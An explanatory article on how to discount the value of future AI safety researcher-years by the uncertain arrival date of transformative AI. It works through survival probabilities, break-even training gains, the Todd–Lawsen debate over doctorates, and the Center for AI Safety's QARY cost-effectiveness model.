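# Discounting the value of an AI safety researcher-year by arrival date

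## Why the date of a researcher-year matters

A researcher-year is one person's full-time research for one year. People who plan careers in AI safety, or who pay for other people's training, have to put a value on future researcher-years, and many of them value a later year less than an earlier one. The main reason is that nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive. Such AI would change the world so much that plans made before it would be largely obsolete. It might arrive while a student is still in training, and research done afterwards may be of little use. Discounting by arrival date means multiplying the value of each future year's research by the probability that transformative AI has not arrived by then. The size of the discount affects choices such as whether to take a doctorate or a short fellowship, and whether a funder should back undergraduates or people who could start work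 next month.

### The work, and how long it takes to learn

Technical AI safety research aims to make AI systems more trustworthy rather than more powerful. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, sorts this research into four areas. Risk assessment measures how likely and how severe a harm is, for instance by testing whether a model could substantially help someone plan a cyberattack. Development means specifying how a system should behave, designing it to behave that way, and checking that it does. Control means monitoring a finished system and stepping in when it goes wrong. Societal resilience means preparing for the failures that still get through, for instance by repairing software flaws faster and sharing reports of incidents.

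The daily work varies a good deal. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a spectrum from empirical research, where people run experiments on current models and write a lot of code, to theoretical research, where they prove theorems or reason about how future systems might behave. Some researchers lead by proposing projects and setting direction, while others carry the projects out. They work at AI companies, universities and nonprofits.

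When a new researcher's work arrives depends on ramp-up, the time between starting training and reaching full research output. According to 80,000 Hours, exceptionally talented people have moved in from other quantitative fields in less than a year, while others may need several years. Most research leads hold a doctorate, but doctoral students can contribute before they graduate, since many contributor roles in theoretical research are themselves doctoral positions. Ramp-up is therefore better treated as a gradual rise in output than as a period of no output followed by full output.

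### Transformative AI, and research that comes too late

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, did much to popularize the term "transformative AI". In 2016 it defined the term as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encountered this definition misunderstood it.

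*Broad Timelines*, a 2026 Forethought essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, ties the term more closely to planning. Ord wants the threshold to mark the point by which plans need to have produced their results, and writes that plans that mature later "are likely to be significantly disrupted". His examples of possible thresholds include AI that could take over from humanity if its aims were misaligned with ours, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. These could happen years apart, so a probability of "transformative AI by a given year" means little unless the forecaster specifies the threshold.

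This could happen to a piece of safety research in several ways. The companies and governments that might have used it may already have made the decisions it was meant to inform. The systems it studied may be very different from those now in use. AI may be able to do the same research faster and more cheaply than the newly qualified researcher. Casper and Mindermann note that developers are already increasing their use of AI to oversee AI internally, including for safety evaluations. In the worst case, a catastrophe has left nobody to use the research.

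Late research probably has some value. A society that survives the transition intact will still have decisions to make about AI, and some findings may carry over. Setting that value to zero simplifies the arithmetic but probably overstates how much value is lost through delay. If a long course of training passes the test even on this assumption, a reader can be a little more confident in the training.

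### Survival probability and break-even gain

Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, so a planner works with a timeline distribution, which assigns a probability to each year in which it might arrive. The planner can use this distribution to calculate the annual chance of arrival, which is the probability that transformative AI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. Statisticians call this the hazard rate. The planner can also calculate the survival probability, which is the probability that transformative AI has not arrived by a given year. "Survival" is a statistical term here and does not refer to human survival.

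Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that the annual chance is 10%. The survival probability is then 90% after one year, 81% (90% of 90%) after two, and about 59% (0.9⁵) after five.

The annual chance can change over time. If a distribution puts ten percentage points on each of the next ten years, the annual chance starts at 10%, but by the sixth year only 50 points remain, so it has risen to 20%. In the tenth year it is 100%. Survival is 50% after five years and zero after ten, compared with 59% and 35% if the annual chance stays at 10%. Two people who agree about next year can therefore disagree about how much to discount research that starts after a doctorate.

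Training can make up for the delay it causes if it raises the researcher's later output enough. The break-even gain is the rise that exactly offsets the delay. In the simplest case, training pushes a whole career back by five years, the student does no research in the meantime, and the career has no fixed end. With a 10% annual chance, the career keeps 59% of its value, so later output has to be 1 ÷ 0.59, or 1.69, times what it would have been, which is a break-even gain of 69%. The table gives the break-even gain for other annual chances and for a one-year delay.

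| Annual chance of arrival | Survival after one year | Break-even gain, one-year delay | Survival after five years | Break-even gain, five-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 5% | 77% | 29% |
| 10% | 90% | 11% | 59% | 69% |
| 20% | 80% | 25% | 33% | 205% |

A one-year course requires a fairly small gain in every row. The required gain in the five-year column is much more sensitive to the annual chance, and roughly triples when that chance goes from 10% to 20%. A fixed retirement date raises the required gain somewhat further, because training then removes years from the career instead of postponing them. With 30 years until retirement and a 10% annual chance, the five-year figure rises from 69% to about 75%.

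### Why a median date misleads

People usually summarize a timeline distribution by its median, the date by which the probability of arrival reaches one half. With a 10% chance of arrival each year, the probability that it has not yet happened is 53% after six years and 48% after seven, so the median falls in the seventh year. Half of the probability lies beyond the median, so a plan that treats the median as a deadline gives no value to anything that happens after that date.

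The error can be large. If transformative AI were certain to arrive at the end of year seven, someone who started research today would get seven years of work done, and someone who trained for five years first would get two. The trained researcher would have to be three and a half times as productive to break even, which is a gain of 250%, compared with 69% under the full distribution. The two figures differ mostly because the full distribution includes futures in which transformative AI arrives late and the trained researcher has many productive years. If the annual chance stays at 10% and year seven passes without transformative AI, the expected wait is still ten more years.

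A median can also make a plan look safer than it is. Five years of training ends before the median arrival date, in year seven, but there is a 41% chance that transformative AI arrives before the training ends.

The median also doesn't show how wide the distribution is. A forecaster might be sure that transformative AI will arrive in year six, seven or eight, with the median again in year seven. Under that forecast, a student will finish a five-year course but have at most three years to use it. A student facing a steady 10% annual chance may never finish, but might have decades of research ahead. The two students should probably make different choices, even though their forecasts have the same median. In the Forethought essay, Ord warns that reducing the uncertainty to one number would be "very bad for your own planning".

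### The general formula

The break-even sums above assume that only the arrival of transformative AI makes later work less valuable. A fuller calculation needs two more quantities. For each future year t, let S(t) be the survival probability, Q(t) the researcher's output in that year, and W(t) the worth of one unit of output in that year. The value of a career, V, is then the sum over all years:

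**V = Σ S(t) × Q(t) × W(t)**

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) uses a shorter, related formula: the value of a little extra safety work is the probability of facing a problem multiplied by the chance that the extra work solves it. The longer formula has separate terms for the researcher and the state of the field, which helps with decisions about training.

Later research should be discounted for three reasons, each of which affects a different part of the formula. The chance that AI arrives first lowers S. Researchers leaving the field lower the expected value of Q; if 5% move to other work each year, 77% remain after five years. Crowding, the fall in the value of one more researcher as the field grows, lowers W. Cotton-Barratt's rough rule for crowding is that when people have very little idea how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises approximately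 with the logarithm of the total resources spent on it, so the value of one extra unit is inversely proportional to that total. The total includes all work done before the solution is needed, which will be less if AI comes early, so W can depend on when AI arrives as well as on when the researcher does the work.

Two considerations favour waiting. Training makes researchers more skilled, which raises Q in later years. Better knowledge of the problem raises W, since a researcher who can see what advanced AI looks like is less likely to spend a year on the wrong question.

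Planners often combine all of this into a single research discount rate, the percentage by which they value research less when it happens a year later. If the annual chance of arrival is 10%, 5% of researchers leave each year and crowding takes off another 10%, a year's delay leaves 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9, or 77%, of the value, so the research discount rate is 23%. After five years, 27% of the value remains, compared with 59% for arrival alone. A single rate is convenient, but it doesn't show how much each factor contributes. Two people who both use 20% may hold different views about when AI will arrive, and someone who also multiplies by a survival probability when the rate already allows for arrival counts the same risk twice.

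Two invented careers, each 30 years long, illustrate how much these factors matter. On the fast route, the researcher works at half of full output in the first year and at full output after that. On the slow route, the researcher spends five years on a doctorate, producing a fifth of full output each year, and then produces one and a half times as much as the fast-route researcher. In both cases, transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, and a year's work counts only if it has not arrived by the end of that year.

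If a unit of research is worth the same in every year, the fast route yields 8.2 full-output researcher-years and the slow route, a doctorate, yields 8.1. If crowding reduces the value of a unit by 10% a year, the totals are 4.3 for the fast route and 3.1 for the doctorate. If better knowledge of the problem instead raises the value of a unit by 10% a year, they are 23.0 for the fast route and 29.4 for the doctorate. All three cases use the same timeline distribution, so two people who agree on it could still give a student opposite advice.

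## What a delay of one year or six years costs

In 2022 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, calculated that starting work a year late reduces a career's value by 6.6%. In 2023 Alex Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, calculated that a six-year delay, about the length of a long doctorate, would reduce it by 55%. Both wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum, and both assumed that work becomes worthless once the AI in question arrives. They then disagreed publicly about what Lawsen's calculation had left out.

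### Levin's estimate and Todd's correction

Todd was responding to a footnote in *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research* by Trevor Levin, posting as tlevin (2022). Levin estimated that each year of delay reduces the lifetime impact of someone in AI policy by 10–20%, assuming that AI was roughly 20 years away and that a person would get about four promotions before then, each of which tripled their impact.

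Levin did not show the calculation, but it could have worked like this. Suppose the promotions divide the 20 years into five jobs of four years each, with a yearly impact of 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81, for a career total of 484. Someone who starts a year late reaches every job a year late, and so loses one of the four years at 81, which is 17% of the total. The first year is worth only 0.2%. Most of the loss therefore comes from assuming that a delay removes the last year of a career rather than the first. Levin added that research careers may depend less on the final years, in which case the figure would be lower. With steady output, each of the 20 years would be worth 5%.

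Todd objected that most people mean "20 years" as a median, while the footnote treats it as a deadline and so ignores the years after it, when the person would be most productive. Todd suggested using an annual chance of arrival. If the median is m years away and the annual chance p is constant, then (1 − p)^m = 0.5, so p = 1 − 0.5^(1/m). A median of 20 years gives 3.4% a year, and a median of ten years gives 6.7%. Todd's rounded figures were 3.5% and 6.5%.

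Todd's main calculation used a 5% annual chance, which puts the median 13 or 14 years away, and let productivity grow by 30% a year up to 100 times its starting level. (Levin's promotions imply similar growth, since tripling every four years is 32% a year.) A one-year delay then reduces lifetime impact by 6.6%. The delay breaks even if it raises the impact of later work by about 7%, because 1 ÷ 0.934 is 1.07. Todd thought a year spent building skills or finding a more suitable path could quite plausibly bring a gain of that size.

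The loss from delay fell because Todd's forecast is spread out, even though its median is several years earlier than Levin's. If AI were certain to arrive after exactly 20 years, a one-year delay would cause a 17.5% loss with the same productivity curve.

### Where the 6.6% comes from

If the annual chance is a constant 5% and the career has no fixed end, starting a year late reduces the total value by 5%, whatever the shape of the productivity curve. If someone starts now, the work they do in the tenth year of their career counts with probability S(10), the survival probability for year ten. If they start a year late, they do the same work in year eleven, and it counts with probability S(11), which is 0.95 × S(10). Every other year's work also loses 5% of its value, so the total falls by 5% whether productivity is flat or rises a hundredfold. By the same reasoning, a delay of k years leaves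 0.95^k of the value.

Todd's figure of 6.6% is 1.6 percentage points higher than 5%, probably because he assumes a fixed retirement date. Someone who starts a year late then also loses their final year of work. If that final year holds a share L of the career's value, the total loss is 5% + 0.95 × L. Todd's comment doesn't give a career length, but a career of just over 40 years reproduces the 6.6%.

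The productivity curve affects the loss from delay only through this last term. In a career of exactly 40 years with Todd's steep growth, the final year accounts for 1.9% of the career's value, and a year's delay loses 6.8%. With flat output, the final year accounts for 0.8% and the delay loses 5.7%. If the career with steep growth lasts only 30 years, the loss rises to 8.9%. A year of retraining therefore loses a good deal more of the career's value for someone who changes career in their thirties than for a new graduate, even if they agree about AI.

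Todd was still making a version of this argument in May 2026, in *Your Biggest Lever*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. Todd said that a person who spends one year becoming 20% more productive makes up the lost year in roughly four or five years, so the training is worthwhile even on a five-year horizon. It actually takes slightly longer. Each later year makes up a fifth of the lost one, so the person breaks even after five years of work, or six years including the training. With a hard stop after five years, the trained person produces 4 × 1.2 = 4.8 years' worth of work, against 5 for someone who never trained. But Todd had criticised Levin's footnote for assuming a hard stop. If the stop instead has a constant annual chance of arriving, and the career has no fixed end, a 20% gain makes up for a one-year delay at any annual chance up to 17%, which corresponds to a median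 of just under four years.

### When the annual chance changes

Levin welcomed the correction but thought a constant 5% rate was too simple. Levin took the conventional wisdom in 2022 to be that risk would be low for the next decade and rise in the 2030s. If so, a constant rate discounts the next decade's work too heavily. Levin had in mind a choice between starting a policy career immediately and first spending a year on community-building (drawing other people into AI safety). Those recruits would begin technical research a few years later, while the risk was still low, so Levin argued that the constant rate made community-building look worse than it was.

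When Todd changed the spreadsheet to a 2% annual chance for ten years and 7% after that, the loss from a one-year delay rose to 8%.

A safer decade increases the loss from a delay. The delay pushes each piece of work through one extra year of risk, and the loss depends on how risky that particular year is. On Todd's productivity curve, the first ten years of a 40-year career hold only about 5% of its value. A delay exposes the other 95%, which comes in later years, to the 7% chance. The weighted average is 6.8%, and retirement adds the remaining 1.2 points. For someone who expects to do their best work in 15 years, the annual chance at that point matters more than next year's.

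That answers only half of Levin's point, because a lower chance of AI arriving in the next decade also makes community-building more valuable. Under the changed forecast, research done in ten years' time has an 82% chance of coming before AI, compared with 60% at a constant 5% a year, a relative increase of 36%. For research done in five years' time, the increase is 17%. The absolute impact that the policy career loses from a year's delay also rises, by 22%. These increases are similar, so the changed forecast doesn't clearly favour either option.

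Todd also recommended giving community-building its own discount rate. If a movement will stop growing once it reaches a certain size, work done a year earlier gets it to that size a year sooner. If the movement is still growing exponentially when AI arrives, doing the work a year earlier is worth roughly the growth rate at that time. Todd returned to this idea when Lawsen published a calculation that did not include growth.

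### Lawsen's six-year delay

In *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, Lawsen (2023) warned against treating a median as a date. The example was a forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. The median was July 2027, but the forecasters gave only a 7% chance to AGI arriving in 2027. They gave a 25% chance to it arriving before August 2024 and an 11% chance to it not arriving before 2050.

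The forecast also gave a 9% chance that the question's criteria had already been met, which left a 91% chance that starting work now would be of some use. It gave a 41% chance that AGI would arrive after January 2029, about six years from the time of writing. If work after AGI is useless, a career that starts six years late keeps 41 ÷ 91, or 45%, of its value. To make up for the delay, the person would have to become about 2.2 times as productive, a gain of roughly 120%.

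That forecast is out of date, since January 2029 was six years away when Lawsen wrote and is now about two. During 2026, the Metaculus median for the first "weakly general" AI system was September 2027, and the median for a "general" one, which has to meet harder criteria, was November 2030. Anyone who uses the method today needs current forecasts and has to decide which of those thresholds would make their work useless.

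Lawsen did not take the numbers literally in 2023 either. No forecast of this kind is very reliable, and Lawsen argued that the extra uncertainty should flatten the distribution, which makes planning around a single date even less sensible. But a flatter distribution may also put more weight on very early arrival, which Lawsen acknowledged counts against waiting.

Dividing 41 by 91 is also a simplification, because it assumes that the annual chance is constant, which it wasn't in this forecast. A fall from 91% to 41% in six years implies an annual chance of about 12%, while a fall from 41% to 11% over the next 21 years implies about 6%. After a six-year delay, work that the person would have done straight away keeps 45% of its value, but work that they would have done from 2029 onwards keeps 69%, because the annual chance is lower in those years.

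The value of a whole career lies in between. A career of steady output keeps 63% of its value if the annual chance stays at 6% indefinitely and the person never retires, and 55% if nothing done after 2050 counts. Training would then have to multiply productivity by 1.6 to 1.8, not 2.2. Todd's second forecast had the opposite shape, with a safe decade followed by riskier ones, so the delay lost more value than the early risk suggested. For somebody who thinks that AI will come either very soon or not for decades, long training should lose less value than their six-year survival probability implies.

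### A doctorate is partly a research job

So far the doctorate has counted as six years without useful work. Lawsen called that model "badly wrong" and preferred to think of a doctorate as an entry-level research job. The comparison is imperfect because the first year or two of an American doctorate is often mostly classes. Lawsen gave two examples of useful research by doctoral students: Alex Turner's thesis and a paper by Collin Burns, who was then only in the second year of a doctorate.

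The comparison also depends on what the person would do instead. Some careers require or nearly require a doctorate, so a person who skips it enters a different career rather than the same one six years sooner. That career may be better or worse for reasons unrelated to AI, and the person will probably spend the first couple of years of it learning the basics too.

These two points can make a large difference to the sum. Suppose the annual chance is constant and a six-year delay leaves 45% of a career's value, as in Lawsen's division. The six doctoral years then hold the other 55%. A student who works at half of full output during the doctorate keeps about 27% of the career's value. To make up the remaining 73%, the student would have to be 1.6 times as productive afterwards (73 ÷ 45). The table gives the factor for other cases.

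| Output during the doctorate | If the alternative is full output from the start | If the alternative begins with two years at half output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| A quarter of full output | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Half of full output | 1.6 | 1.4 |

The required gain is about 35% in the most favourable case, compared with 120% for a pure delay. Every cell uses the same forecast.

It is harder to say how much of a student's output should count. One reader, commenting on Lawsen's original short note, agreed that a five-to-seven-year programme loses much less value if the student works directly on important problems, but had found that academia steers people towards whatever journals will publish. A supportive supervisor helps. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, by someone who started a doctorate in technical AI safety in Germany and then left, is more pessimistic. It argues that most academic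 papers have no effect on the world, partly because academics don't hear which problems are urgent inside AI companies and partly because they lack the computing power to work on the largest models. On that view, a student might publish steadily and still belong in the top row of the table. The piece does accept that a doctorate is a good place to develop research taste, the ability to tell promising ideas from poor ones, which would raise output later.

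Lawsen shared some of these worries. If AI arrives soon, it will probably be a scaled-up version of current systems, which are easier to study in industry than in a university. A doctoral place also does not guarantee that the student can work on anything relevant to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. Lawsen also thought it looked like a plain mistake to start a doctorate without first checking whether one could get a research job directly.

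### Is a year of work now worth more than a year later?

Todd agreed with much of this, including the point about research during the doctorate, but thought the 45% figure understated the case for urgency "quite a bit". Lawsen's sum weights every year before AGI equally, and Todd gave several reasons why earlier years should count for more.

The most quantitative argument for working early concerned community-building. Todd estimated that the AI safety community was growing by at least 40% a year, and that if timelines were short it would still be growing by 10–20% or more when the danger arrived. Because people who join a growing community early bring in others, work done a year earlier is worth 10–20% more. Todd concluded that a year of work now would be worth 3 to 10 times as much as a year of work in ten years.

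The range is a little high for those growth rates. Compounded over ten years, 10% gives a factor of 2.6 and 20% gives 6.2. A factor of ten requires 26% a year. Todd wrote "10–20%+", and growth that started at 40% and slowed could average 26%, so a factor of ten is possible. But the community would have to grow faster for most of the decade than Todd expected it to be growing at the end.

Todd thought that research itself could also be many times more valuable now than in ten years, though he gave no figure. Some results depend on earlier ones, so 100 people working for one year won't get nearly as far as ten people working for ten years.

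If the community-building percentages applied to research, six years of lost growth at 10% a year would divide the 45% remaining in Lawsen's calculation by 1.77, leaving 25%. At 20% a year, 15% would remain. The doctorate would then have to make the student between 3.9 and 6.6 times as productive, instead of 2.2 times. Together, growth and arrival would remove 20–27% of the value for each year of delay. The lower figure matches the 20% annual discount that the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, used in 2023. But Todd offered the percentages for community building, where early work multiplies by recruiting more people, which most research papers don't do.

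Todd's remaining reason was leverage, which here means how much a given effort changes the outcome if AI arrives at a given time. If the community can have more influence in futures where AI comes early, its members should act as though AI will come sooner than they expect. As an example, Todd assigned equal probabilities to AI arriving within ten years, in the medium term and later still, and suggested that the best division of people across the three might be about 70%, 15% and 15%. Some people would still spend years building skills, but fewer than if people were divided by probability alone.

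Todd gave the 70/15/15 split without deriving it. Cotton-Barratt's rule of thumb is that the chance of success rises with the logarithm of effort, which implies dividing people among the cases in proportion to probability times leverage. With three equally likely cases, Todd's split is right if effort has 4.7 times (70 ÷ 15) as much leverage in the early case as in either of the others. Whether it does seems to depend on the kind of work. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* concluded that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably have the most leverage if full automation of AI research is 2–10 years away, with direct work having the most towards the short end of that range. It favoured timelines of more than ten years for efforts to make the future better once a takeover has been avoided.

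Todd has since put more emphasis on the benefits of delay. A later forum comment by Todd said that many people should be building up their influence into the 2030s, even at some risk of being too late, because investing in skills or organisations can make a person about ten times as influential. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026, Todd suggested that someone who has spent ten years rising in government might be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. If a tenfold gain is realistic, it outweighs a six-year delay at any constant annual chance of becoming too late below about 32%. Few doctorates can offer that much, and the person in Todd's example was working in government the whole time.

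### Lawsen's replies

Lawsen accepted that a fuller model would include the growth of the field. But the model omitted many other factors too, and including several of them would make delay look less harmful. Work done after AGI is probably worth something, especially if AGI means only that a system has met the criteria of a Metaculus question. People who work shortly before AGI will know much better what it looks like. If a field grows mainly by adding junior people who need direction, as Lawsen thought AI safety had, an experienced research lead becomes more useful as it grows.

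Todd's 2022 model delays the whole career, so the person reaches every level of seniority a year late. Lawsen's most important reply was that a doctorate is closer to cutting off the most junior years. The student misses the work they would have done as a beginner, but leaves the doctorate with much of the experience those years would have given them.

Under Todd's assumptions, the loss from a six-year doctorate depends heavily on how much more productive it makes the student. Consider a 40-year career with a 5% annual chance of arrival and productivity that grows by 30% a year up to 100 times. If the whole career starts six years later and the retirement date stays fixed, it loses 36% of its value. If the student produces nothing for six years but comes out as productive as six years of work would have made them, the loss is only 1.5%, because beginners on this curve produce so little. A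 real doctorate presumably falls between the two, since it may teach some things faster than a job does and others, such as how to manage people, hardly at all. On a flatter productivity curve, the early years are worth more and the gap between the two figures narrows.

The last reply was that leaving a doctorate is easier than entering one, so a student whose timelines suddenly shorten can leave and start work. This limits the student's loss. At the 12% annual chance in Lawsen's forecast, someone who leaves after two years has lost at most 23% of the career's value, compared with 55% for the full six.

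Leaving a PhD may be harder than it sounds. According to *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, many students who ought to quit don't, partly because it feels like failing or letting people down. Before starting, its author decided to re-evaluate later and to be prepared to leave, and found that this made the eventual decision easier. A student who counts on being able to leave should probably do the same.

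Lawsen also saw that changing one's mind could favour starting work early. If timelines shorten because AGI has arrived, it is too late to act, but if it becomes clear that AGI is much further off, there is plenty of time to adjust, for example by going back for a doctorate. That is a reason to act as though timelines are short, though Lawsen wasn't sure which of the two effects was larger. Todd agreed that there were reasons why work could become more valuable closer to AGI, said the original comment should have included them, and found the points about keeping options open interesting.

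### How far the decision depends on timelines

Neither of them settled whether Lawsen's title was right. Another commenter, Tristan Cook, thought the post had not shown that it was. Cook agreed that people should not plan around a median or defer entirely to Metaculus, and that personal fit matters. But most estimates of when AGI would arrive had become earlier over the previous few years, and Cook thought it very plausible that fewer people should therefore take doctorates. One could express this as a higher bar for personal fit. An adviser might reasonably tell people not to worry much about timelines because of the adviser's own beliefs about AI, but Cook argued that the adviser should then also explain how the advice would change under other beliefs.

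Lawsen replied that the title followed from the claims that different timelines don't change the value of the options very much and that personal fit can change the value of a doctorate enormously. Lawsen added that first deciding how many people the community needs on each path and then allocating them usually seemed a poor way to guide individual careers. Cook disagreed with the claim that timelines make little difference.

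Todd probably gave the best answer to this, commenting that a change in someone's median from 25 years to 20 should not affect the decision much, but that the probability of AI within ten years might. Converting medians to annual chances shows how the sensitivity grows. The figures below are for a pure six-year delay, with a constant annual chance and no fixed retirement date.

| Median arrival | Annual chance | Value left after six years | Break-even gain |
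|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 2.7% | 85% | 18% |
| 20 years | 3.4% | 81% | 23% |
| 10 years | 6.7% | 66% | 52% |
| 5 years | 12.9% | 44% | 130% |

Moving the median from 25 years to 20 raises the required gain by five percentage points. Anyone would struggle to estimate the benefit of their own doctorate that precisely, and the quality of their supervisor could easily matter more. Moving the median from ten years to five raises the required gain by 78 points. Lawsen's title fairly describes the first two rows. By the last row, a student needs a doctorate that more than doubles their later output, or one that lets them do useful safety research from an early stage.

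## The Center for AI Safety's 20% annual discount

In July 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a model of how much safety research different programmes produce per dollar. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* covers four ways of bringing students into the field, and the Center evaluated programmes for working researchers in the same way. It was estimating what a funder gets for a million dollars, whereas Todd and Lawsen had asked how much one person loses through a delay. Most students won't do research for years, so the Center's results depend heavily on how fast later research loses value. The Center set that rate at 20% a year.

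### What counts as one QARY

The model's unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is a year of full-time work (40 hours a week for 50 weeks), done now, by a research scientist of average ability at the peak of their productivity. The topic must be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop people fooling AI systems with specially designed inputs. Other research is weighted for each way it differs from this standard.

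| Weight | What counts as 1 | Other values |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher type | Research scientist | Professor 10, engineer 0.1, doctoral student 0.1 |
| Ability | Average machine learning researcher | About 0.9 to 1.5 for students in the programmes |
| Relevance of the topic | Adversarial robustness | Trojans (hidden behaviour planted in a model) 10, topics with little bearing on safety 0 |
| Career stage | Peak productivity | About 0.5 midway through a doctorate |
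| Date | Now | 0.8 in a year's time, 0.64 in two years |
| Staying in AI research | Certain to stay | The probability of still being in the field |

The QARYs from one participant are the product of these weights, added up over 60 years:

**QARYs = type × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (research time × relevance × productivity × date × chance of staying) dt**

This formula is a more detailed version of the general one for the value of a career. It gives leaving the field a weight separate from the 20% discount, so a year's delay can reduce a person's expected research by more than 20%.

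A programme's benefit is the number of QARYs its participants produce minus the number they would have produced without it. The simplest example in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would work from year 2 to year 60. The programme leads them to work on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant. Each student therefore adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, and the programme produces 11.6, or 58 QARYs per million dollars.

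That example does not discount for date. As an illustration, a 20% annual discount would reduce the 58 working years to the equivalent of 2.9, and the result from 58 QARYs per million dollars to 2.9.

### Results per million dollars

The student programmes varied widely in size. The Atlas Fellowship gave high-school students a scholarship and a ten-day residential course. ML Safety Scholars (MLSS) was a summer course for undergraduates, which the Center had already discontinued. The student group was a composite of expensive, intensive groups at top universities. The stipends paid undergraduates to do safety research. For professionals, the Center looked at a prize for detecting trojans, and a workshop and a social event at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference.

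| Programme | QARYs per $1 million | QARYs gained | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS social | 29,000 | 150 | $5,200 |
| NeurIPS workshop | 3,300 | 360 | $110,000 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | 390 | 26 | $65,000 |
| Undergraduate stipends | 340 | 17 | $50,000 |
| Student group | 140 | 50 | $350,000 |
| MLSS | 19 | 6.4 | $330,000 |
| Atlas Fellowship | 4.7 | 43 | $9 million |

The professional programmes did well mainly because they were cheap. The social event cost about $15 per participant, and the prize and the workshop cost a few hundred dollars at most. The Center assumed that the programmes changed people's research only slightly. For the trojan competition, for example, it assumed that 2% of the research done by scientists, professors and doctoral students moved to trojans afterwards. These small changes still add up because the participants were already doing research and a professor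 counts as ten scientists.

The figures per million dollars are easy to misread, because the social cost only $5,200 and could not have used a million. The Center expected the social to scale much less well than the workshop, and thought that a funder with a large budget would want to support several programmes.

### Why 20%?

The Center for AI Safety based its 20% discount mainly on how research fields grow. Topics in machine learning often grow exponentially at first. When a topic has three researchers rather than 300, one more person is more likely to do work that nobody else would have done, and has more influence over the field's direction. The Center's example was mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the internal parts of a neural network do. If it had started a year earlier, it might have had 20% more researchers by 2023. The Center thought even 30% was plausible. It mentioned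 shorter timelines only in brackets, as one more reason for a high rate, so the 20% is not a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive.

The argument for the discount combines crowding with early influence, and crowding alone supports it less than it seems to. Suppose transformative AI arrives in 2036 and the field will have done 10,000 researcher-years of work by then. An extra researcher-year brings the total to 10,001, whether someone does it in 2027 or in 2035. Someone working in 2027 may solve an easier problem, but another researcher would probably have solved it later. If findings simply add up, researchers will know about as much in 2036 either way.

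Crowding does favour early work if the findings are useful straight away, as when researchers test a model that a company is about to release. It also favours early work if AI might arrive while the field is still small, since later work would then come too late. Cotton-Barratt's rule that the value of extra work is inversely proportional to the total gives a rough discount for findings that are useful straight away. If the total grows by 25% a year, the value of an extra unit falls by 20% a year (1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8). A 30% discount requires growth of 43%.

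Early influence is the stronger argument. Like Todd's case for early community-building, it rests on the work of people who would not otherwise have joined. But it applies best to people who start a topic or set its direction. A researcher who joins 300 others in interpretability probably won't make the field grow much faster.

New topics also keep appearing. Conference papers on dangerous-capability tests, on monitoring and on deception by AI systems have gone from almost none to dozens in a few years. A student who finishes training in 2031 might work on a topic that doesn't exist today, and start as early in its development as the first interpretability researchers did in theirs. The Center's rate probably overstates the loss from arriving later for someone who can move to a new topic.

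The Center kept the discount at 20% after considering others' view that research will become more valuable with time, because the most useful work needs more advanced models and better concepts. It partly agreed, and expected research on deception and power-seeking to become more relevant once AI agents were established. But it thought the first advanced AI would probably be built on language models, so people could already study small versions of the later problems. It also argued that benchmarks and evaluations should stay useful even if the technology changes.

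### What the rate does to a career

At 20% a year, research done eight years from now is worth 0.8⁸, or 17%, of research done today, so one year now is worth about six years then. Eight years is roughly how long an undergraduate about to start their third year would take to finish a doctorate. Someone who thinks research becomes 20% more valuable each year would trade one year now for only 0.23 of a year then. Under these two views, the value of the same student's future research differs by a factor of about 26.

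The table illustrates the effect of other rates, counting each year's research at its value at the start of that year.

| Change in value per year | Years of research in eight years' time worth one year now | Ten consecutive years, starting now | Ten consecutive years, starting in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% less | 17 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| 20% less | 6.0 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| 10% less | 2.3 | 6.5 | 4.7 |
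| No change | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 20% more | 0.23 | 26 | 45 |

At a 20% annual discount, ten years of research count as about 4.5 undiscounted years, and even an endless career would count as only 5. Starting three years later roughly halves the total.

An outside estimate for AI Safety Camp, a programme for new researchers, shows how much the discount matters. The estimator first assumed that each new researcher would cost $30,000 and contribute ten QARYs. That gives 333 QARYs per million dollars, about the same as the undergraduate stipends. After someone pointed out the 20% discount and the low weight for engineers, the estimator cut the ten years to 4.5 and counted only half of the participants, which lowered the result to about 75 QARYs per million dollars. Participants usually take time to enter the field, and a three-year delay would halve that figure.

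### How the rate changes the rankings

A higher discount rate makes student programmes look worse relative to professional ones. The stipends (340) and the trojan competition (390) are close enough that a slightly lower rate would probably reverse their order. The rate doesn't change the order of the professional programmes, because they all affect research that starts immediately.

The weights for date, career stage and staying in the field together reduce the professional programmes' results by a factor of about 14. For the student programmes, the factor depends on the participants' age. It is about 20 for the student group, about 50 for MLSS and the stipends, and about 70 for Atlas, whose participants are high-school students. The student group's factor is the lowest among the student programmes because some of its members are already doctoral students.

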